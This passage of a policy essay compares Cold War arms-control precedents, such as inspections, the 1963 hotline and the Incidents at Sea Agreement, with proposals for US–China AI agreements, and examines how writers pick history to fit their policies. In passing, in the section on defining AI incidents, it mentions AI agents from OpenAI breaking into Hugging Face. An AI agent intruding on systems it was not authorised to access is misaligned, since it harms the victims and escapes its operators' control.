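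Some people who want to slow AI doubt that a treaty could get that far. In Shapira's podcast episode *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it, and said the technology to confirm a Chinese slowdown doesn't exist yet. He and his brother Edouard run Gladstone AI, a company that has interviewed arms-control negotiators. The technology is the more serious problem, because arms limits have taken effect without Senate ratification. Congress approved the SALT I freeze on launchers by an ordinary resolution, which didn't require a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept most of SALT II's limits for years without ratifying it.

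Panda (2026) concludes in *Trust, but P(verify)* that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. He wants technical work to begin now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. The missile treaties support his view of worst-case thinking, since violations of them mattered less than critics feared, but the Soviet germ weapons programme is evidence against it because the worst case there was roughly true.

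### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect most underground explosions from far away but couldn't always tell them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. It had lowered its request from about 20 visits a year to seven, but Nikita Khrushchev offered three. That April he told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three because he thought John F. Kennedy would settle for that number, and that he felt misled when the Americans asked for more.

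In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) says that neither number of visits, three or seven, came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. Suppose, with invented figures, that instruments record 70 unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union in a year and that ten are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random, three visits have about a 37 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven have about a 68 per cent chance. With only one secret test, the chances fall to about 4 and 10 per cent. Seven visits would clearly have been better against a series of tests, but scientists could not determine whether 68 per cent was enough.

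The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and Soviet leaders suspected that the inspectors would be spies. The partial ban the two countries signed in August 1963 covered only tests that each could detect without entering the other. It left out underground tests, which were hard to inspect, because of the fear that cheating would go undetected. The arms race continued, and both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground.

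Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this kind of failure in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A government will accept limits only if it can see that its rival is keeping them. But the access that proves compliance can also reveal where the rival's weapons are, how good they are and how to destroy them. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reassure one side without endangering the other, and often no such level exists. One of their main cases is Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein suspected that UN weapons inspectors were helping the United States to target him, and in 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services.

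Fear of what inspection would reveal explains the Soviet record better than a general tendency to cheat does. Moscow accepted satellite monitoring in 1972 because the Americans were already doing it, but refused inspectors because it feared espionage. It accepted inspectors more easily in 1987, for missiles that it was about to destroy and whose secrets would soon matter little. Under New START, each side put soft covers over the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Negotiators and engineers could sometimes devise inspections that both sides would accept where none had existed.

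Daley doubts that this will be as easy for AI. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set size and let monitors confirm it. Chips and data centres would record how much computing they did. But better tools for analysing those records would also let the monitors infer how the model was trained, the secret the developer most wants to keep. If the developer hides more, doubt grows, and opponents at home can use it to demand more access. Daley's main claim is that solving one of these problems can make another worse.

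His argument seems right about the danger, but the nuclear record suggests that the problem doesn't always get worse. Covers and neutron readings made inspections both more useful and less revealing. We don't yet know whether engineers can do the same for AI chips, and Baker regards this work as essential. Daley also thinks a warning system could appeal to both countries only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent, a condition Dodge and Hochberg would recognise. A country that believed its lead would be decisive would have no reason to warn its rival.

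Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies to democracies too. In 1987, after Gorbachev accepted inspections anywhere and at any time, Washington withdrew its demand for them, partly because American intelligence agencies and defence contractors didn't want Soviet inspectors in their facilities. MIRI's draft would have Chinese inspectors review the training code of American AI companies, which might well object before Beijing does.

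## Are hotlines and incident agreements a better precedent?

Many writers avoid the problem of inspection by proposing measures short of a treaty. These measures put no limits on AI, so nobody has to check compliance. They include having the United States and China warn each other of accidents, compare ways of testing models, or simply keep talking. When these writers cite a Cold War precedent, it is usually the hotline.

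In War on the Rocks, Erica Lonergan treats the September 2026 summit as confidence-building and acknowledges the weaknesses of such measures. A government can easily drop a voluntary promise, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped reporting on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. Negotiators can also come to value the process more than its results. But Lonergan thinks even a broken promise has some use, because a rival that suddenly departs from an agreed routine gives a kind of warning.

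R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written the week before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, uses the hotline to argue against treaties. R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, supports talks but tells the administration not to sign anything. It fears that talks will drift into binding limits that the United States would keep and China wouldn't. As warnings, it cites the Washington Naval Treaty, which Japan renounced in 1934, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke. It considers the hotline a good example, valuable for keeping rivals in touch during crises, "not for producing arms control treaties".

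### How much should the talks attempt?

In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander argued in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* for something even more modest than a hotline. They want government experts to meet regularly and share research on a few dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons built with AI's help, and AI errors that damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. The technology analyst Paul Triolo had suggested a "crisis management mechanism" with agreed red lines, but they thought that was too much to hope for in the next round. Two months later Trump and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel, which went further than MacCarthy and Schonander had expected, at least on paper.

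One proposal takes as its model the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. It argues that each country had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge, so the leaders only had to negotiate when and how to say so. But Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, recalls in a column carried by Mint that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. Washington and Moscow took less time to agree on the hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

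Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each country would improve its own safety work and let the other see some of it. In a passage quoted by Jewish World Review, he warns that leaders on both sides will otherwise assume the other is neglecting safety to win. Gewirtz and Sheehan also accept that neither country is ready to slow down in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026). The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) adds that the talks should stay separate from the trade dispute, so that neither government can use safety as a bargaining chip.

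MacCarthy and Schonander name no Cold War precedent, but the nuclear withdrawals of 1991 would fit their argument. In September of that year, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two leaders signed no treaty covering these steps and sent no inspectors. However, Bush had openly invited Gorbachev to respond, so the two decisions were less independent than MacCarthy and Schonander would like. American officials also later complained that Russia had not completed the steps Gorbachev announced.

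*America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a Foreign Affairs essay by Knight and Singer (2026), cites a less familiar episode, in which American scientists told the Soviet Union about technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They mean permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without permission. In December 1962 a Pentagon lawyer described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear it. Knight and Singer want American and Chinese experts to discuss safety testing in the same guarded way.

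This is a good precedent for sharing a principle while keeping the engineering secret, but it shows little about cooperation with China. In the 1990s China reportedly asked for help with the same kind of lock, and Washington refused. The refusal may reflect a risk described in RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), that helping a competitor make its technology safer can also help it advance. Castro's *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) cites US–Soviet collaboration on nuclear safety more generally. The two governments signed their main agreement on the safety of power reactors in 1988, two years after Chernobyl.

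These authors also disagree about whether to start with military AI. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) calls it the most tractable subject, because both countries want to avoid an unintended war. One question it raises is what should happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with the other's. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) also describes agreements on AI and nuclear weapons as promising, but calls the old treaty system unlikely to work among three nuclear powers. MacCarthy and Schonander would instead keep to risks that experts can treat as technical problems.

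R Street's fear of drift is reasonable, since some supporters of the talks do want them to go further. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* hopes that easy information-sharing will grow into "genuine technical and political cooperation". The Center for American Progress expected no treaty from the September talks but wanted the two sides to start discussing how to slow AI development. Singer (2026) warns in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain* that agreeing only on what is easy today could leave both countries with rules that soon become obsolete.

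### What the hotline carried

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the U.S. government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages home by commercial telegraph. According to *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled praying that the messenger would go straight to the Western Union office without stopping to chat with a girl. The hotline that followed in 1963 was a pair of teleprinters, because both governments thought leaders would be less likely to misunderstand each other in writing than over the telephone.

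Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, was the first to use the hotline in a crisis, on the morning Israel attacked Egypt in June 1967. He and Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages in six days. When Israeli forces struck the Liberty, an American intelligence ship, Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards it were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have feared that the Americans were joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop advancing into Syria. Johnson replied that he was pressing Israel for a ceasefire, and moved his Mediterranean fleet closer to Syria, knowing that the Soviets would notice.

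In October 1973 Brezhnev used the hotline to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. But his most serious message, the threat to send Soviet troops, reached Kissinger through Dobrynin. Washington let Soviet intelligence discover the worldwide alert that followed instead of using the hotline to explain it. Ruhl also counts the invasion of Afghanistan among the crises that leaders used the hotline to try to calm. Jimmy Carter used it to demand that Brezhnev withdraw. Brezhnev claimed in reply that the Afghan government had invited the troops, which made Carter angrier.

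Lonergan says the United States used the line in 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. That fairly describes Johnson's message about the Liberty but leaves out the threats sent over the line. The hotline gave each leader a quick way to send a message that the other would know was genuine. Ruhl is right that its overall effect is hard to judge, because most crisis messages are secret and nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline.

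### Rules for ships and aircraft

The Incidents at Sea Agreement arose from a more routine danger. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other around the world, often at close range. Two Soviet warships scraped the American destroyer Walker on successive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

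John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It required ships to follow the international rules against collisions and to keep out of each other's formations. Ships watching the other side had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, but the agreement set no minimum distance. Crews could not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks, and pilots could not stage mock attacks on them. Each country had to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of any activity on the high seas that might endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

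By one American account, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by the mid-1970s. The agreement probably caused much of the drop, because it banned the behaviour that had led to them, though détente may also have made captains more careful. The navies kept up their annual reviews even in the tense early 1980s. Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), thought it helped that naval officers dealt with each other directly and with little publicity.

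The rules in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement worked less well when the two governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The Americans were sailing through waters the Soviet Union claimed, to assert a right of passage that the Soviets rejected. The captains knew the rules, but neither government was willing to give way.

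Warner, by then a senator, and his colleague Sam Nunn had wanted American and Soviet officers to work side by side in joint crisis centres. In 1987 the governments settled for Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, an office in each capital that would send routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests, and left crises to the hotline. Under New START, the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 of these notices by early 2023.

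In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the work of their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres to cyber incidents. Barack Obama used that channel in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. This is a useful precedent for an AI channel because the problem involved software and was hard to prove. However, Russia denied responsibility.

### The hotline was a signed agreement

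The hotline and the measures that followed it were all set up by formal agreement, although R Street contrasts the hotline with such agreements. In the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, for example, each superpower promised to tell the other at once about an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

| Measure | Signed | Connection to arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | June 1963 | Delegates negotiated it at a disarmament conference in Geneva |
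| Hotline upgrade and Accidents Measures Agreement | September 1971 | Both came out of SALT |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 25 May 1972 | Signed in Moscow the day before SALT I |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres | September 1987 | Carried the notices required by the INF Treaty and later treaties |

R Street is right that none of these agreements reduced either country's weapons. But American and Soviet officials negotiated several of them alongside limits on weapons, often in the same talks, so the record doesn't show that they would have achieved as much if Washington had refused to accept such limits. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* cites the 1972 Moscow summit for its missile treaties, and the two countries signed the naval agreement at the same summit. That agreement also restricted what captains could do, and R Street would presumably dislike similar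 restrictions in an agreement on AI.

R Street's naval example is weaker than it looks. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, but the limits applied until the end of 1936, and Congress had for years funded fewer ships than the treaty allowed. The treaty had also held Japan to three-fifths of America's battleship tonnage, even though the United States could easily have outbuilt Japan. In some ways, the treaty restrained Japan more than it restrained the United States.

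Ruhl makes a better case for copying these measures because he treats them as agreements to sign. He proposes an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modelled on the 1971 agreement, which also required advance notice of some missile launches. The AI version might require notice of large training runs or of new military systems that use AI. These notices would not impose any limits, but they would reveal more than a hotline does, and R Street would probably see them as part of the drift it warns against.

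### Calls that Beijing didn't answer

The United States and China already have hotlines, and their record is worse than that of the US–Soviet hotline. In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provided for regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air but set no rules for ships or pilots. The two governments added a line between the capitals the same year and a military telephone link in 2008.

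On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans landed on the island, where China held them for 11 days. Elmgren and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that nobody in Beijing answered the hotline then, or in 1999 after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade. The two militaries did not hold a special meeting under the 1998 agreement until that September, months after China had released the crew.

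After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Six months earlier, China had cancelled several sets of military talks, including the maritime meetings, because Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. The maritime meetings resumed only in April 2024.

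In all four cases, Chinese leaders thought the United States had wronged them, and they stayed silent in protest. They have answered when they wanted reassurance. In October 2020, when Chinese officers feared an American attack, General Mark Milley told his Chinese counterpart by phone that none was coming.

The Soviet comparison leaves out geography. American and Soviet ships met in many seas, and both navies wanted safer encounters. Most US–China encounters take place near China, where Beijing would like American patrols to stop, so rules that make the patrols safer are worth less to Beijing. In 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on rules of behaviour somewhat like the US–Soviet rules of 1972. Yet the Pentagon counted over 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

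The closest US–China precedent for an AI channel is probably the 2015 cyber agreement. Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not steal business secrets by hacking, and the two sides arranged regular talks and a hotline. Chinese hacking seemed to fall at first, but the talks faded under Trump, and American officials soon accused China of breaking its promise. CNAS treats this record as a reason for vigilance but still favours talks.

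Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, nevertheless take the 1998 maritime agreement as a model. They argue that a dialogue between Washington and Beijing can last if it meets regularly, stays narrow and is useful to both. The long gap after Pelosi's visit counts against this. Elmgren and Koh address the problem more directly by proposing to put the AI channel in civilian agencies. They also want the agencies to use it for routine exchanges, which would make silence more noticeable and give officials some practice. They note that a call on the military link requires 48 hours' notice, so the link would be useless if an AI system were attacking hospitals.

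Even when both sides answer the hotline, it may not be enough if they interpret events differently. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute to reassure China. The Chinese team thought the carrier was now in a better position to attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications.

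### What counts as an AI incident?

The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) argues that the 1963 hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. Without an agreed definition of an AI incident, officials would not know when to call.

The objection is sound for an arrangement that requires governments to report incidents, but its historical basis is doubtful. The 1963 agreement said only that the hotline was for emergencies, and it didn't define one. The first crisis in which leaders used it was a conventional war in the Middle East. The superpowers didn't describe the nuclear accidents they would report until 1971. The 1972 naval agreement listed forbidden acts but never defined "incident". Washington and Beijing could likewise open a hotline first and work out later what they must report.

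As a starting point, Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or tampered with, and so endangers life or property enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude problems that develop slowly, and they would handle attacks by either government through other channels.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, three specialists differed on what should trigger a notice. Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into a website in either country should. Kyle Chan of Brookings would look for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included both deliberate attacks using AI and research accidents. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese company the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Triolo's test would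 require a notice, but Chan's might not. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, cites Sisson's admission that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely different kinds of AI crisis are.

The two governments also fear different things. Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese policymakers worry more about AI's political and social effects, such as fake videos of their leaders, than about losing control of a superhuman system. Beijing might want to report a fake video of Xi that Washington would regard as satire. Both governments worry about cyberattacks and runaway systems, so these are the obvious place to begin. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, recommends starting with misuse by people outside government, including measures to reduce cyber incidents involving AI.

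A clear definition would still not make a government admit an embarrassing accident. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, which the 1971 agreement didn't cover, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for almost three days, until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. That October a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire near Bermuda, and Gorbachev told Reagan within a day or so. The agreement hadn't changed since Chernobyl, but Gorbachev had seen how much the silence had hurt him.

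A government may not know that an AI accident has happened. Triolo told VOA that each country would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI learned of the July break-in from Hugging Face, so if a similar attack had hit a Chinese company, Washington could not have warned Beijing before the victim noticed it.

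## Do writers choose the precedent that fits the policy they already favour?

R Street cited the 1963 hotline to argue that Washington should sign nothing with Beijing on AI, while Ruhl cited it to argue for a signed agreement. Either could have drawn a conclusion from the hotline, or reached the conclusion first and then looked for support. Historians and political scientists have tried to distinguish these two kinds of reasoning, mostly by studying presidents and their advisers.

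### Two columns on a sheet of paper

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard examined how American officials had misused history and proposed habits that might help. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes the main ones. Before officials discuss what to do, they list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone offers an analogy, they write down the similarities and differences between the two situations. They also trace the issue's history on a timeline, bet on the outcome they expect, and ask what new evidence would change their minds.

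Ernest May thought that anyone who can't list at least three similarities and three differences between a precedent and the present should consult a historian, according to the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* (Graham Allison and Niall Ferguson, 2016). Allison had compared the US–China rivalry with Europe in 1914 and found seven of each. He concluded that war was more likely than he had thought, but still unlikely.

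Neustadt and May's best example of history used well was the Cuban Missile Crisis. Kennedy's advisers dropped comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade as unhelpful, but the memory of Pearl Harbor helped turn Kennedy against a surprise air strike. Even here, people's views of the Pearl Harbor analogy tended to match their views of the policy. Robert Kennedy opposed the strike and pressed the comparison, while Dean Acheson wanted the strike and called the comparison false.

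May's minimum is easy to meet. Someone comparing the INF Treaty with an AI agreement could note that in both cases two powers lead all others, distrust each other and worry about cheating. They could just as easily note that governments owned the missiles, that inspectors could count them, and that Gorbachev was a very different leader from Xi. A writer could list all these similarities and differences and still be wrong about why Gorbachev signed, because making the comparison doesn't require checking the history. In 2023, Kissinger and Allison listed three differences between nuclear weapons and AI but still left MIRVs out of their account of SALT. The timeline that Neustadt and May also recommended would have been more likely to reveal that omission.

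### What Khong found in the Vietnam records

In *Analogies at War* (1992), Khong asked whether historical analogies shape leaders' decisions or merely help leaders defend them. He concluded that they do both. An analogy can help leaders define the situation, judge the stakes and think of a response. It can also help them judge whether an option would work, whether it is right and how it might go wrong.

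A decision-maker who reasons from precedent sees that a current event shares a feature with an earlier one and expects the same outcome. This inference is sound only if the feature helped to cause the earlier outcome. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* points out that the logic and its weakness are the same whether someone is choosing a restaurant or deciding to invade Iraq.

Khong's main case is Lyndon Johnson's decision to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Some officials compared Vietnam with the Korean War, which implied that the North was an outside aggressor and that American troops could stop it. Another comparison was with the 1938 Munich agreement, which gave part of Czechoslovakia to Hitler, and it implied that giving way would lead to a bigger war. A third was with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese communists defeated the French in 1954, and it implied that the United States would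 lose too. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued for the comparison with Dien Bien Phu and against the one with Korea. In October 1964 he listed several ways in which Vietnam differed from Korea, including the lack of a United Nations mandate and of a stable government in the South. His list was much like the kind Neustadt and May later recommended, but it didn't change the decision.

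Khong used declassified records and interviews with senior officials to judge whether an analogy had influenced a decision or only justified it. An analogy probably mattered if officials relied on it among themselves before deciding and it explains why they picked one option over similar ones. If they mentioned it only in speeches afterwards, it was probably just a justification. A general wish to contain communism explains why Johnson intervened in Vietnam, but not why he sent troops while increasing the bombing only gradually. The Korean War analogy explains both choices, because American troops had saved South Korea but had also provoked China into the war by advancing too far. Khong's test is imperfect because officials also try to persuade each other in private.

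Khong also found that policymakers often use analogies badly, partly because they choose them for superficial similarities. Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, uses Khong's work to explain why Barack Obama's officials compared Afghanistan with Vietnam. She adds a second shortcut, availability, which is choosing whatever comes to mind most easily.

### Why the test is hard to apply to published essays

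A published essay resembles the speeches in Khong's study more than the private memos. It presents the policy and the precedent together, without showing which came first or which other precedents the writer considered. Drafts, emails and interviews might show this, but nobody seems to have collected them for AI strategists.

Two writers changed their policy and their use of history followed, which is a little evidence that writers choose precedents to fit. Dario Amodei cited Atoms for Peace and 1991 in 2024, when he wanted a coalition of democracies to race ahead, and mentioned SALT in 2026, when he had come to favour pacing. Niall Ferguson kept détente as his model while his main worry moved from American weakness to American recklessness. But AI also advanced a great deal in those two years, and someone facing a new problem may honestly find a different precedent more useful.

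### Fourteen texts compared

| Text | Episode cited | Lesson drawn | Main omission | Policy recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Shared benefits, backed by power, can buy restraint | Failure of the Baruch Plan | Build a lead, then offer China a deal |
| Amodei, 2024 | Atoms for Peace, 1991 | Sharing benefits isolates adversaries until they join | Atoms for Peace mainly courted countries other than the rival | A coalition of democracies with the lead |
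| McGuire, 2026 | INF Treaty | A rival accepts limits once it knows it has lost | Missile defence held up the treaty in 1986 | Convince China that it can't catch up |
| Dodge and Hochberg, 2026 | Versailles, Soviet nuclear agreements | Dictatorships cheat and democracies comply | Treaties Moscow kept while inspectors were present | Reject AI arms control and build fast |
| Brundage and Werner, 2025 | US–Soviet arms control, joint nuclear test measurements | Rivals can cooperate on shared dangers | The pressure that came before some agreements | Compete less threateningly and negotiate now |
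| Kissinger and Allison, 2023 | SALT | Talks limited the growth of arsenals | MIRVs | Private talks between leaders, then joint scientific advice |
| Lyons, 2026 | SALT | Agreement doesn't need trust | How SALT turned out | Verified commitments on military AI |
| ChinaTalk, 2024 | US–Soviet arms talks | Rivals won't hold back while progress is fast | MIRVs | More talks, without expecting restraint |
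| Niall Ferguson, 2024 and 2026 | Détente | Rivals can limit dangers while competing | Nixon's use of China to press Moscow | Many slow talks, later AI arms control |
| Sanders, 2026 | Reagan and Gorbachev | Enemies can negotiate at a dangerous time | The missiles each side had to trade | A pause and a treaty |
| Baker, 2023 | Nuclear inspections | Strong verification can work | Soviet germ weapons | Track chips, starting with a limited system |
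| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Five arms treaties | Each measure is practicable | How several of the treaties fared | Ban the largest training runs |
| R Street, 2026 | Hotline | Crisis contact works without arms control | The hotline was a signed agreement from a disarmament conference | Talk, but sign nothing |
| Lonergan, 2026 | Hotline, naval rules, Helsinki | Modest measures reduce miscalculation | Threats sent over the hotline | Confidence-building with China |

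This sample was gathered by hand, so it can't show how common any habit is among AI strategists, and another reader might name a different main omission for some of the texts. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, was more systematic. She searched academic databases and the web by keyword and found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. But she was mapping what scholars take from that history, not checking whether they select it to suit a policy. She also left out works that make no recommendations for AI, so an author who studied the nuclear record and found nothing useful in it would probably not appear.

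### Three signs of selection

Writers draw opposite lessons from several episodes in the table. McGuire uses the INF Treaty to argue for a bigger lead before talks, and Sanders uses it to argue for talks now. Lyons takes SALT as a reason to seek verified commitments, while ChinaTalk draws little hope of restraint from the same period. Hatz found the same disagreement over the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from it that a shocking new technology can briefly make radical proposals respectable. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a plan that locks in one country's advantage will look unfair to that country's rival.

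If writers draw opposite lessons from the same precedent, that alone doesn't prove they chose the history to fit their policy. An agreement that took eight years and several leaders has many causes, and two writers can each be right about one of them. The two readings of the Baruch Plan are compatible, because governments took the plan seriously and the Soviet Union still rejected it as unfair.

Omissions are better evidence that writers choose precedents to fit the policy they favour. In 12 of the 14 rows, the missing fact would have weakened the author's case. The pattern appears both among writers who want to race and among those who want agreements. The count probably exaggerates the pattern, because a critic checking an argument looks first for facts that count against it. The count also doesn't show whether an author hid a fact or didn't know it.

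The exceptions are texts that leave out facts that would have supported their case. The history of MIRVs would have supported Kissinger and Allison's call for early restraint, as well as ChinaTalk's doubts that rivals would hold back. Kissinger may not have wanted to return to the subject, since he had helped to keep MIRVs out of SALT. Dodge and Hochberg also left out their best evidence, the Soviet germ-weapons programme. None of the first four texts in the table relies on SALT either, although some historians think Nixon used it to steer the competition towards American strengths.

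A writer searching hard for support would have found these examples. Their absence suggests that many writers use the few episodes they already know and remember them in a way that suits their argument. Familiarity explains this better than deliberate distortion does.

Some authors report history that weakens their case. Niall Ferguson concedes that Soviet leaders refused to discuss limits until they had caught up. Baker describes four countries that built secret nuclear facilities despite inspections. Scher and colleagues say that a precedent doesn't show a measure will work. Lonergan notes that Russia dropped its voluntary promises in 2023. So writers are far from reporting only the history that suits them, at least in the longer and more scholarly texts.

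But these admissions rarely change the recommendation. Niall Ferguson still argues that China should negotiate because it is behind. If he would recommend the same policy whichever way the Soviet Union had behaved, the precedent contributes little to his argument. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, seems to be an exception. He found that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security, and concluded that researchers should not postpone AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because rivals would be close behind and leave little time for it. If the security had worked, his case against waiting would have been weaker.

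### Did treaties prevent nuclear war?

Writers with very different aims mistakenly give arms control much of the credit for the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), Charles Ferguson, an investor and documentary director (not Niall Ferguson, who argues for détente), calls the nuclear order "remarkably successful". His evidence is that few countries acquired nuclear weapons, nobody used them and nuclear powers fought no direct wars. The last claim is wrong. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, with hundreds of soldiers killed on each side.

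It is also hard to tell how much arms treaties contributed to the success he describes, because his nuclear order includes NATO, early-warning systems, the American promise to defend allies and export controls, which may also have helped keep the peace. The United States and the Soviet Union had already avoided nuclear war for the 18 years before the hotline, through the Korean War, two Berlin crises and Cuba, with almost no agreements about nuclear weapons in force.

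Eighty years without nuclear war is weak evidence of whether treaties mattered a great deal or hardly at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year without treaties and half that with them. The chance of avoiding one for 80 years is then about 45 per cent without treaties and 67 per cent with them, so halving the yearly risk makes the peaceful outcome only one and a half times as likely. Luck may have mattered too. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

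Charles Ferguson judges the nuclear treaties generously, but he thinks AI treaties would be unwise and unlikely to succeed, because software is easy to hide and inspectors would be tempted to spy. His account of the past still helps his argument, since making the nuclear age look orderly makes AI look worse by comparison. He discloses stakes in six AI venture funds and in Nvidia, among other companies, though his complaint about weak export controls on China runs against his interest in Nvidia.

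Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want the opposite policy and make a stronger claim for treaties. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and say that nuclear policy offers a "satisfactory template" for AI arms control. They write that arms control has "demonstrably decreased" the likelihood and potential severity of armed conflict, but support this with a list of weapons that treaties limited or abolished. Removing weapons can make a war less destructive, but the list doesn't show that it made war less likely.

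Fujimoto and Benz also oversimplify the history. They say the American nuclear advantage had largely disappeared in the early 1960s, but in 1962 the United States had more than seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. They list MIRVs among the dangers that led governments to arms control, but the first SALT agreements didn't limit them. They then suggest that a reader could replace "nuclear weapons" with "AI" in their summary and see a similar story, but this is easier because the summary leaves out facts that complicate the story.

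To their credit, Fujimoto and Benz explain why they chose the nuclear precedent, which authors seldom do. They think the dangers are comparable, and they say the superpowers left the longest record of enemies agreeing on measures they could verify. They also say that AI researchers already have intuitions about nuclear deterrence, and that adding other comparisons, such as chemical weapons treaties, would interrupt the argument of a short paper. Relying on existing intuitions is sensible for teaching a new subject, but it amounts to choosing a precedent because it is familiar.

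They also concede that their central premise, the success of arms control, "may be incorrect". They discuss the Biological Weapons Convention, where governments never agreed on inspections, partly because the same research serves both medicine and war and so many companies and countries can do it. They expect military AI to be harder still. Yet they conclude that such obstacles make the work more urgent, so they again keep their recommendation despite the evidence against it.

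### Including the failures

One way to avoid picking a convenient precedent is to study many attempts at control before drawing a lesson. Lamberth and Scharre did this in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with agreements going back to 1868. They ask how much governments want to control each weapon, given its military value and its horrors. They also ask whether governments can control it, given how clear the rule is, whether armies can obey it, whether rivals can check compliance, and how many countries must join.

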